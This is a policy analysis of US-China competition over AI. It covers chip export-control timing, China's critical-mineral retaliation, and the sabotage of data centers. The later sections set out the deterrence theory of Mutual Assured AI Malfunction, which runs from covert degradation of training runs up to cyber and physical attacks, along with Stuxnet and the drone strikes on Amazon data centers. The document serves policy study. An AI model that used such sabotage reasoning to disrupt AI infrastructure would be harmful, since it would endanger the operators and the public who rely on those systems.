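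The stockpile might last until China can make replacements. The bank UBS expects China to mass-produce immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind of DUV, within two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. That would be between 2028 and 2031. If the memory makers' machines cover their expansion until 2029, their wait for Chinese machines might be anywhere from zero to about two years.

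UBS's earlier date may be optimistic. Huawei is coordinating and funding China's lithography machine makers, but their main model uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography lenses only to ASML. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, reports that Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC are still testing the machine. UBS doesn't expect China to have a viable extreme-ultraviolet machine within ten years.

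### Sudden, frozen and sliding controls

A coalition could cut off chips all at once, set a fixed performance limit, or set one that it raises as China's own chips improve. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* (July 2025) calls the fixed limit "freeze-in-place" and the rising one a "sliding scale". It associates the first with Biden and the second with Trump.

A frozen limit gets stricter over time without any new rule. If the best chips double in performance every two years, a chip that just meets the limit has half the performance of the best after two years and a quarter after four. A sliding limit that always allowed chips two years behind the best would keep the ratio at one half. In the worked example, a frozen limit lowers *p* gradually, while a sliding one might keep it fairly steady.

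Supporters of a sliding limit hope to keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, but Rhodium doubts this would work. If better Huawei chips lead Washington to allow better Nvidia chips, Beijing would have an extra reason to support Huawei. Chinese companies would also keep preparing for another ban unless Washington lifted the controls completely.

A sliding limit on chips would leave the limits on chipmaking machines in place. Rhodium thinks Washington would keep the limits on machines even while letting China buy better chips, because Nvidia's advantage depends on Huawei having trouble making its own.

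Washington has often acted suddenly. American suppliers stopped installing equipment in Chinese factories and withdrew their workers within days of the October 2022 rule, according to Steinfeld's *Chips, China and Choke Points*. In April 2026, the Commerce Department sent letters that immediately banned sales of equipment to several plants owned by the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026). The November rule on renting chips also took effect almost at once, except for existing data centers.

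These measures are still a weak test of sudden denial. The rules came suddenly, but stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips made China's loss of computing power gradual.

### Stockpiling or a cliff

Critics of gradual denial can argue that it gives China time to escape the restrictions. A coalition that announced a five-year schedule would probably see a rush of orders in the first year. The Dutch restrictions illustrate the problem, because buyers knew when they would take effect. A machine that arrives a month before a ban can make chips for years afterward. A coalition that wanted a pause might therefore get only a small, late slowdown.

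Sudden denial doesn't prevent stockpiling, though. The three Chinese companies that wanted a million H20s had begun preparing in 2024 for a ban that Washington had not announced. American officials also give hints that Chinese buyers can take as warnings without a published schedule. In late November 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Washington would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, as Tao reported.

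It is harder to say how much controls speed up substitution. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* credits them with spurring both Chinese companies and the government to build a domestic supply chain. Chinese AI chip designers turned to domestic suppliers after the November rule, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*.

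But another paper from the same think tank, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, argues that China was already committed to replacing foreign machines. The Chinese toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before Biden's controls. China also made the most progress in the kinds of equipment that no government had restricted. Both papers can be right if the government had wanted Chinese machines for years and the controls persuaded fabs to buy them. If so, the coalition would lose some of its advantage through gradual denial, but China would have worked on substitutes under any schedule.

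The argument that gradual denial avoids a sudden loss of power fits Powell's theory, but how fast China loses power matters more than when the export rule takes effect. A sudden ban on new chipmaking machines would have a gradual effect, because China's existing machines would keep running. It would also leave China no time to place a last rush of orders. Suddenly ending China's access to rented computing power would hurt it within days, and an immediate ban on repairs could shut down production lines it was relying on.

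A coalition worried about both stockpiling and war would therefore do best to end machine sales without warning but phase out rentals and repairs. The phase-out would give China some time to adapt, but it would slow China's AI companies less in the first year than cutting off everything at once. That is a serious drawback if the first year matters most.

### Does faster AI progress shorten the window?

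The right timing for export controls depends on how soon AI could change the balance of power. The International Center for Law & Economics argued in *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* (2025) that controls could give the United States an advantage if transformative AI arrived within two or three years. If it took a decade or more, China could build its own chip industry first, and the controls would have cost American companies sales for little benefit.

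The same difference affects China's incentive to fight. A three-year stock of machines is reassuring if the important developments are ten years away, but much less useful if they are two years away. Faster progress also makes the same lag more dangerous. If AI research sped up fourfold, an eight-month lag would represent as much progress as 32 months did before. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to this problem and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before any country builds superintelligence.

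Chinese companies might still keep up by copying American models and methods. But tighter access to Nvidia chips and new limits on distillation could widen the gap through 2027, according to a CNBC report cited by Tao. Faster progress therefore probably shortens the window for acting, as long as the controls hold and AI proves very important in war.

China's leaders don't seem to think they have only two or three years. They refused hundreds of thousands of H200s, which were left in Hong Kong. Rhodium describes a government focused on spreading AI through factories, logistics and robots under its "AI+" program, where the benefits should build up over many years. The program is weaker evidence than the refused chips, because a government short of training chips might choose the same policy even if it feared losing a race.

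Chinese leaders might sharply lower their estimate of *p*, even without a new export rule, if an American model suddenly showed that AI could find submarines or disable missile defenses. This would affect their incentives much as sudden denial would, and a stockpile of chips might not reassure them.

A coalition that wants everyone to pause would have to persuade Beijing that very powerful AI could arrive soon. If it did so while denying China chips and racing ahead itself, it would also persuade Beijing that waiting is dangerous. The argument is much safer to make if the coalition also caps its own training.

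## Retaliation through critical minerals

China has responded to American chip controls mainly by restricting exports of minerals that foreign factories need. These restrictions have stopped some car production abroad and won concessions from Washington without force. But they work through bargaining, and a coalition that withheld chips to enforce a pause would have less to bargain with.

### Why these minerals matter

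China's position is strongest in gallium, which refiners get as a by-product of turning bauxite into aluminum. AI processors use silicon, but chips made from gallium compounds can handle higher frequencies and more power, so they are used in radar, satellites and lasers. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a US Geological Survey fact sheet, finds no effective substitutes for them in many military uses. American companies reported using only 19 tons in 2025, and the country's imports of the metal cost about $15 million.

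Germanium goes into fiber-optic cable, infrared lenses and solar cells for satellites. Antimony hardens the lead in bullets and batteries and makes plastics less flammable. Rare earths are 17 metals used mainly in strong, compact magnets for electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. A little dysprosium or terbium, two of the heavier rare earths, keeps those magnets working when they get hot. Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* says that every American missile guidance system contains rare-earth magnets.

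Refining gives China more leverage than mining does. The United States mined 51,000 tons of rare earths in 2025, more than any country except China (Johnston 2026, *Rare Earths*). But it still imported all of its heavy rare earths, because no American company could yet sustain commercial-scale refining of them (Johnston 2026, *Rare Earths (Heavy)*). China has a much larger share of refining than of mining for the rare earths used in magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*.

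China is weaker in antimony. *Antimony* (Klochko, 2026) estimates that China mined 40,000 of the world's 110,000 tons in 2025. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that China imports over 65% of its antimony concentrate and that refineries elsewhere are partly idle because they lack ore. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) explains that nobody has good figures for germanium because most producers don't publish their output.

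| Mineral | China's share of mining | China's share of refining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | None mined separately | 99% | Schnebele |
| Germanium | No reliable figure | Largest producer, share unknown | Tolcin |
| Antimony | 36% | No firm figure, but China also refines imported ore | Klochko; World Economic Forum |
| All rare earths | 69% | No single figure | Johnston |
| Magnet rare earths | About 60% | Over 90% | IEA |

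### How China has retaliated since 2023

On July 3, 2023, China announced that exporters would need licenses for gallium and germanium from August. Three days earlier, the Netherlands had published its limits on exports of chipmaking machines, after pressure from the United States. Exporters in China had to name a committed end user, which made it hard for foreign buyers to rebuild their stocks. The price of gallium inside China rose 75%, from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). China's exports of germanium metal fell by about half between the first nine months of 2023 and the same months of 2024. The United States made no concessions and tightened its chip controls in October 2023.

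China retaliated again on December 3, 2024, a day after the United States imposed controls on high-bandwidth memory. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also banned sales to the American military of any goods with both civilian and military uses.

These bans raised prices more than they cut supplies. The price of antimony in Europe rose from about $23 a kilogram in August 2024, when China first announced export licenses for it, to $63 in mid-2025, according to S&P Global's *Antimony Market Report* (2026). Yet American imports of antimony oxide rose from 24,000 tons in 2024 to 39,000 in 2025. Imports of gallium metal more than doubled, at prices about 30% higher. Traders presumably sent some Chinese material through other countries, much as they have sent Nvidia chips to China. The germanium ban did more harm. American imports of the metal fell by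 two-thirds, although extra imports of germanium dioxide made up part of the loss.

The US Geological Survey estimated in November 2024 that a complete cutoff of gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01% of GDP. The United States again made no concessions.

China had much more success in April 2025, when it began to require licenses for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. The immediate trigger was the tariffs Trump had announced on most of the world two days earlier, not chip controls. But Triolo argues that years of chip controls had pushed Beijing to build the licensing system it used.

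The licenses applied to sales to every country, which made them harder to evade than a ban on sales to one country. China's exports of rare-earth magnets fell by about three-quarters in May from a year earlier, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week. The IEA reports that several carmakers cut or temporarily stopped production. By 2026, dysprosium, terbium and gallium cost around five times as much in Europe as in China. The price of yttrium oxide rose from under $10 a kilogram to nearly $1,100 by May 2026, according to The Oregon Group, which publishes research for investors.

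This time the United States made concessions. In May 2025 it cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%, and China made a matching cut. In July the United States let sales of chip-design software and Nvidia's H20 chip resume, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the H20 decision as part of the rare-earth deal.

On October 9, 2025, ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, China announced far wider controls. It added five more rare earths, processing technology, and battery materials. It also claimed authority over goods that foreigners make abroad, as the United States does under the foreign direct product rule. A Korean company could have needed Beijing's permission to sell a product to a German company if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the product's value. Officials would have reviewed case by case any application involving advanced chips or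 AI with military potential.

The IEA estimates that full enforcement could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That is the value of the goods that depend on these materials, so actual losses would be much smaller if factories had stocks or got licenses. Rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value, but a missing part worth a few dollars can stop a car from leaving the factory.

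Most of the October rules never took effect. Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea on October 30, and China suspended the rules for a year. It then suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule, cut one of its tariffs from 20% to 10% and dropped its threat of an additional 100% tariff. It did not lift its chip controls as part of the truce, although Trump announced the H200 sales less than six weeks later.

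Mineral restrictions seem to have won concessions only when they did broad damage. Washington tolerated higher prices for gallium, germanium and antimony, but negotiated within weeks of car factories starting to close. The two rounds that won concessions came during a tariff war that Washington wanted to end for other reasons, so the restrictions may be only part of the reason it conceded.

### Where the truce stands

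| Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licenses for gallium and germanium (2023) and antimony (2024) | In force worldwide |
| Ban on sales to the American military (December 2024) | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States (December 2024) | On hold until January 27, 2027 |
| Licenses for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force worldwide, with easier licenses for some exporters |
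| Wider rare-earth and battery rules (October 2025) | On hold until January 10, 2027 |

The truce left more of China's export controls in place than American officials had suggested. In November 2025, they said that China's new general licenses, which cover many shipments at once, would effectively end the April 2025 controls. Johnston's *Yttrium* (2026) reports that those controls were still in force a month later, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that they were still in force in December 2026. The truce also hasn't stopped smaller measures. In June 2026, China put ten American companies on its export control list, according to Seth's *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (2026).

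On November 9, China extended its suspension of the October 2025 rare earth controls by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A week later, the US government published its rule on renting chips, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

China could have retaliated simply by letting the ministry's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony expire on November 27. Instead, on November 24, the ministry extended the suspension to January 27, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the ministry, who called the extension a sign of goodwill.

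Zhou was less reassuring in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). He said that China was waiting patiently for Washington to decide, had many options, and would judge the rule by its effect on Chinese companies. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained a "re-escalation switch". Xi also has a party congress in 2027 and probably doesn't want a trade war before it.

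China seems to be waiting to see how strictly BIS enforces the rule. It gives up little by extending the suspension of its mineral export ban by two months, and doing so gives Washington a reason to be lenient. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), noted that the extension expires at roughly the same time as the tariff deal. The deal and the holds on the October 2025 rules and the Affiliates Rule all end on January 10. Washington has since announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess factory capacity, though people familiar with the plans told reporters that total rates would stay within the agreed levels. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Florida in December.

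### Does a cheaper answer make war less likely?

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations calls the standoff over chips and rare earths "mutually assured disruption". In *Trump-Xi + Mutually Assured Disruption + Boeing, Beef, and Beans*, a May 2026 podcast with Patterson, he argues that neither the United States nor China has the upper hand and that both will probably have to live with this unhappy balance.

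On a hopeful reading, minerals give China an alternative to force. Japan in 1941 had nothing to withhold that the United States badly needed, so its leaders saw only submission or war. China's leaders can cause serious economic damage within weeks by embargoing minerals, and can lift the embargo whenever they get a deal. They can also point to the embargo as proof that they have responded, which makes military restraint easier to defend at home.

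The history since 2023 fits this reading. China has had several chances to connect chip controls to Taiwan and has restricted mineral exports instead. But this evidence comes from disputes in which China's losses were modest. Beijing probably would not have considered force even if it had lacked the minerals to retaliate with, though nobody knows.

An economic threat is also a less reliable deterrent than a nuclear one, because a government that expects to survive the punishment may accept it. China's leverage seems to have contributed to a year and a half of looser American chip policy, but it did not prevent the November rule. Washington may have doubted that China would break a truce that also benefits Chinese exporters. If so, each side's restraint gives the other a reason to escalate a little further.

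Both sides have learned to impose more damaging controls. China began by requiring export licenses for two minor metals, and within 27 months it was claiming authority over foreign factories. The number of mineral products under Chinese export controls has tripled since 2023, according to the IEA. Triolo expects China to build a control system like the American one, including rules that apply abroad.

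Restricting mineral exports could also help China prepare for a war, rather than serve as a substitute for one. Mallaby points out that the United States used up many missiles and interceptors in its war with Iran and needs rare earths to build new ones. China's ban on sales to the American military has stayed in force throughout the truce. If it works, the United States will rebuild its stocks more slowly, which would make a fight over Taiwan look more winnable to Beijing. The ban could have that effect even if China intended it only as retaliation.

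### How long the leverage will last

High prices encourage other countries to open mines and refineries. Record antimony prices in 2025 drew several new smelters into the market, according to Fastmarkets' *Antimony 2026*. American prices fell by about a quarter from June to November 2025, the month China lifted its ban. By 2026 the European price was back near $27 a kilogram, not far above where it had started.

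Replacing China's supply of rare earths will take much longer. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (BOFIT, Bank of Finland, 2026) notes that refining outside China is growing but still small. The IEA calculates that existing and announced refineries outside China could handle about two-thirds of the magnet rare earths that will be mined there by 2035, while planned magnet factories could use only one-third. Building a refinery costs 20% to 150% more outside China than inside it, and running one costs about 50% more. Some equipment for making high-performance magnets has only one supplier outside China.

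Diversifying the supply of magnet rare earths would cost about $60 billion over ten years, by the IEA's estimate, which is less than 1% of the value of the production that China could put at risk in a single year. Customers would hardly notice higher rare-earth prices, since tripling them would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. Private investors hesitate mainly because China could lower its prices and bankrupt them. Governments can fix this by guaranteeing prices. The Pentagon has also lent a California producer $150 million to build a plant that separates heavy rare earths.

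In theory, a state that is losing leverage has a reason to use it early. Powell's work on gradual shifts in power suggests that this incentive should be weak for China, because its leverage over minerals will decline slowly. Triolo expects mineral controls to constrain American policy toward China for a decade. The American advantage in chips may not last that long if Chinese fabs expand quickly. China's leaders could then reasonably expect their position to improve, which would give them a reason to wait.

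Stockpiles could reduce this vulnerability much faster than new mines. The IEA puts the net cost of stockpiling 11 high-risk materials, for every country outside the dominant supplier, at less than $900 million a year. A coalition planning strict chip denial would be foolish not to stockpile first. But Beijing would notice, because its export licensing lets it see who is buying, and it could refuse to supply a stockpile. If it concluded that the coalition would be able to ignore an embargo within a year or two, it would have an incentive to impose one now.

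### What total denial would change

It was easier for China to be patient in November because it had not yet lost much. The Straits Times cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress that rented data centers abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. BIS may still license some of the renting. A coalition enforcing a pause would try to stop all of it, along with H200 sales and probably repairs to chipmaking machines. Zhou's test is the effect on Chinese companies, and by that test Beijing would have to respond.

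China's most likely first step would be to let the October 2025 rules take effect. They are already written and would hit every member of the coalition. China could then offer licenses to countries that left. It has singled out an American ally before. In February 2026, it put 20 Japanese organizations, including Subaru, on a watch list for goods with military uses. If a magnet shortage closed German car plants, the German government might care more about getting magnets than about limiting the size of Chinese training runs.

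A coalition that had paused its own AI companies would be less vulnerable to mineral restrictions that slowed chip production, because it would need fewer new AI chips and could tolerate delays in making them. But it would still need critical minerals to make cars and missiles.

Finding something to offer China in return for ending a minerals embargo is the harder problem for the coalition. In 2025, Washington could trade chip-design software or H20 sales for rare earths because nothing vital depended on withholding the software or chips. A coalition that believed unrestricted AI development might kill everyone could not sell China the AI chips unless China also observed a pause. It could offer lower tariffs, more ordinary chips or an end to the Affiliates Rule. These concessions would benefit China and resemble what Washington gave up in South Korea, but they would not restore China's computing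 power.

A hypothetical example shows how an embargo's chance of success could affect the risk of war. Suppose China would lose 2 units by imposing a minerals embargo, 20 by attacking and 10 by going without the chips. If an embargo has a 60% chance of getting the chips back and an attack has a 50% chance, China's expected loss is 10 if it does nothing, 6 with an embargo and 25 with an attack, so the embargo is best. Now suppose China's leaders think total denial will leave them defenseless, so the loss from going without the chips is 50, and the coalition is so determined that an embargo has only a 10% chance of working. The expected loss is then 47 with an embargo and 45 with an attack, so China would prefer to attack. If the embargo had a 20% chance of working, its expected loss would be 42, and China would again prefer it.

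In this example, China needs at least a little hope that a minerals embargo would succeed to choose it over force. A coalition that made itself immune to an embargo and refused to discuss terms would be safer from economic damage, but in more danger of an attack if China's leaders were frightened enough. Offering China equal membership in the pause would lower that danger, because China could then use its minerals to bargain over the terms.

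## Sabotage of data centers

A state that can't buy AI chips could try to narrow the gap by disabling its rival's. China could probably interrupt some American AI work, but it would struggle to stop that work for long without risking a war between nuclear powers. China would be most tempted to try this if a coalition denied it chips while rapidly advancing its own AI.

No government is known to have attacked a data center to slow a rival's AI development. The evidence consists of a much-debated theory of deterrence, earlier sabotage of weapons programs, and the Iranian drone strikes that damaged three Amazon data centers in March 2026.

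### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that great powers could keep each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the argument that September and answered its critics. It has four steps:

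1. A country that alone had superintelligence could build weapons its rivals couldn't match, and might even make their nuclear forces useless. No rival could rely on its promise not to use them. Rivals would also be in danger if the country lost control of the AI.
2. Rivals can see such a bid coming, because frontier AI takes vast concentrations of hardware and most AI companies are poorly protected against foreign spies.
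3. Rivals can disrupt it. The data centers are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and the supply of the best AI hardware is fragile.
4. Governments know all this, so they expect a bid for dominance to fail and don't make one.

The possible measures form an escalation ladder, with spying at the bottom. The next step is covert disruption, which degrades a training run without revealing who did it, followed by open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply. Physical attacks are near the top. A government would start with the lower steps to show that it was alarmed and willing to go further.

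Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to discuss this ladder in advance, let each other verify what their data centers are doing, and avoid fortifying them. Plan A proposes a treaty based on the same idea, which would put each country's data centers within its rival's reach.

Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while China and the United States both have them.

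### Would a rival know when to act?

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in many small steps. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an April 2025 critique, Wildeford and Delaney ask which step China would treat as intolerable. They also doubt that China could see enough to decide, since a developer might conceal its work or spread it over many sites, and even a rival that found every data center might misjudge what the AI inside could do. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 guest article in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

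Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI with no humans involved. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They add that red lines can be vague and still work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying how severe it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid.

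The comparison with the power grid is limited because everyone would notice a national blackout, while AI research is becoming automated gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI improving itself have arguably begun, since AI coding agents already do crucial engineering work. This alarmed Amodei enough that he called for a slowdown in September 2026, but Beijing did not treat it as crossing a line.

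Even fairly good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is really making a bid for dominance. If spies would raise the alarm in 90% of years with a real bid and 10% of years without one, an alarm would be right only about a third of the time. A government that attacked on every alarm would usually be attacking a project that didn't threaten it.

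Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that mutual sabotage can keep AI development slow only if a country can detect and stop a forbidden project faster than its rival can finish it. Inspections would help the country act sooner, and dismantling data centers or chip factories would slow the rival down. They note that a country with both measures in place would be close to the negotiated halt they prefer. Without such measures, they aren't sure the arrangement would be stable, and they rate its risk of war as high.

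### What happened to Amazon's data centers

On February 28, 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against Gulf states, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). The next day, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, called this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

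AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). Cloud companies divide their data centers in each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. In the Emirates, two of the three zones went down together. The usual backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once (Christian, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, 2026). Banks, payment services and food delivery companies had outages.

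On April 30, two months after the attack, AWS still expected repairs to take several more months, and Ars Technica estimated that full recovery could take nearly half a year, according to The Slop's *Iranian drones hit AWS data centers, repairs will take months*.

Iran said it had targeted Amazon deliberately. AI may have been part of the reason, since the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* adds that the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. The strikes are good evidence that fairly cheap weapons can close a data center for months. But Iran was already at war and hitting many other targets in the Gulf, so its strikes on AWS are almost no evidence that a state at peace would attack a data center over AI.

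### How much an attack could achieve

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organization RAND, thinks the threat behind MAIM isn't credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. By contrast, Iran hit three sites in nearby countries whose own forces had not attacked it.

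China could delay a particular training run without attacking hundreds of sites, because the biggest runs depend on a few very large clusters. Catching up in total computing power would require a much larger attack. In Rhodium's stricter scenario for 2027, the United States has 12 times as much computing power as China, so China would have to disable about 92% of US capacity to catch up. In the looser scenario, the United States has seven times as much, and China would have to disable about 86%. Stricter chip denial therefore gives China more reason to attack but makes a partial attack less useful.

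Cyberattacks could hit many sites at once and might be easier to deny than physical attacks. The most commonly cited precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged machines at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz before researchers discovered it in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Stuxnet probably destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced. Estimates of the delay to Iran's program range from almost nothing to about two years.

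Barnett and Scher also list Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. The North Korean case is closer to a conflict with China, because North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried to use a version of Stuxnet there and failed.

Sabotage also gets harder to repeat, because the victim learns from each attack what to fix. Barnett and Scher ask whether the number of workable methods would eventually fall to zero. Destroying a data center would also leave trained models and research ideas intact if the company had copies elsewhere.

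### Whether to make data centers harder to attack

Mazarr proposes that the United States hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, and that it and China formally promise not to attack each other's. He calls this approach "Resilient Equilibrium". Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also argue for a more resilient AI industry, however fast AI develops, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

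Hendrycks and Khoja think heavily fortifying data centers would be dangerous, because it would leave a rival unable to stop a bid for dominance. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could agree not to put data centers in bunkers or on submarines, partly for this reason.

Both views could be right at different times. A rival has little reason to attack a site it can't damage, but it might attack while the defenses are still being built because it can see its chance disappearing. Hendrycks and Khoja expect hardening to take a long time and to slow down the country that does it, so the dangerous period could last for years. A coalition would be safer hardening its data centers during a pause, when a rival would have less to stop.

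### Reprisals, and whether the threat deters anyone

An attack on American data centers could bring a severe response. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out the sabotage, because its purpose is to stop the project.

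That answers the narrower point about attribution, but not the objection about reprisals. A government deciding whether to sabotage a rival still has to consider how the rival will respond. It will be more willing to try if it expects to remain anonymous, but the victim might then blame the wrong country or treat an ordinary breakdown as an attack. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a state that doesn't know its systems have been compromised might enter a crisis too confident in them.

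The threat may also fail to restrain a country that badly wants superintelligence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argued that giving up an AI program leaves a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the country might as well try. Suppose success is worth 10, holding back is worth 0, and sabotage would stop the attempt and destroy equipment worth 3. If sabotage works with probability *s*, trying is worth 10(1 − *s*) − 3*s* on average, or 10 − 13*s*. The country holds back only if *s* is above about 77%.

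If sabotage did damage worth 20, a one-in-three chance of success would be enough to deter the country. But an attack that destructive would be much more likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even against a government determined to race, because it could steer that government away from the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, and force it to spend money on defenses. This is reasonable, but slowing a race somewhat is a much weaker result than the restraint MAIM is supposed to produce.

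### Which side would attack first?

The most detailed study of AI as a cause of preventive war is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025). It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at a broad range of tasks. They consider war unlikely, but think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting it.

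This partly reverses the usual worry about chip denial, because the country with the lead might be the one that attacks. It might do so because it would know better than its rivals, from experience, what the technology could do. If chip denial began to fail and China was catching up, members of the coalition might consider sabotaging Chinese data centers. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues already allows such measures against those outside the treaty.

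Burdette and Demelash weigh the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict seems inevitable anyway. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that the danger is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting lead. The danger is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a country that is behind can expect to catch up.

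Mazarr thinks superintelligence is more likely to arrive slowly and unevenly, in many small steps, with no single moment at which one country becomes unbeatable. He also cites reports that Chinese experts don't foresee a sudden strategic defeat, which is consistent with Beijing's refusal of most H200s. The pace of AI progress in 2026 makes a gradual arrival less convincing, but uneven progress could still leave a rival able to defend itself.

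### What chip denial changes

Burdette and Demelash's four considerations can be applied to China under two kinds of chip denial.

| Consideration for China | Coalition denies chips and races | Coalition denies chips but has paused |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Large, and possibly fast | Small while the pause lasts |
| What an attack could achieve | Delay a dangerous project | Little, since the project has already stopped |
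| Cost of an attack | Possible war with a nuclear power | The same, and the coalition might end its pause |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable | More likely | Less likely, especially if China can join |

A coalition that races to build advanced AI while denying chips to China comes close to what Hendrycks and Khoja call a bid for dominance, and they regard sabotaging such a bid as self-defense. Chinese leaders could use the same argument to justify sabotaging the coalition's data centers. Pausing AI training would make that argument much weaker, but only if Chinese leaders could confirm that the coalition had paused. A coalition that kept millions of chips ready could resume training within days, so a Chinese government that couldn't inspect the coalition's data centers might still regard them as a threat.

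Denial also removes some of China's reasons to leave foreign data centers alone. At present, China would hurt its own companies by disrupting the foreign sites where they rent computing power. If the coalition ended the rentals, China would lose nothing of its own by attacking those sites.

China would have fewer data centers at home than the United States, and so fewer targets for sabotage in retaliation. But it could not easily replace lost chips, so even a small reprisal might do lasting harm. The United States could also retaliate in other ways, such as attacking Chinese power stations or cutting off ordinary chips. Having less computing power to lose would therefore make China only somewhat more willing to sabotage American data centers.

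Stealing American models is usually safer than sabotage. A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article counted theft as a form of MAIM because theft narrows the gap between rivals. But a country needs chips to run a stolen model at scale, so chip denial makes theft less rewarding and sabotage relatively more attractive. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of stealing their rivals' best models or disrupting their development. China's program is far stronger than Russia's, but strict chip denial would push it in that direction.

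China may already have some of the means to sabotage American data centers. In February 2024, American security agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had entered the networks of US energy, water and communications companies, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied this. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, with no mention of chips. But data centers need a lot of electricity, so access to energy networks intended for a war over Taiwan could also be used against AI companies.

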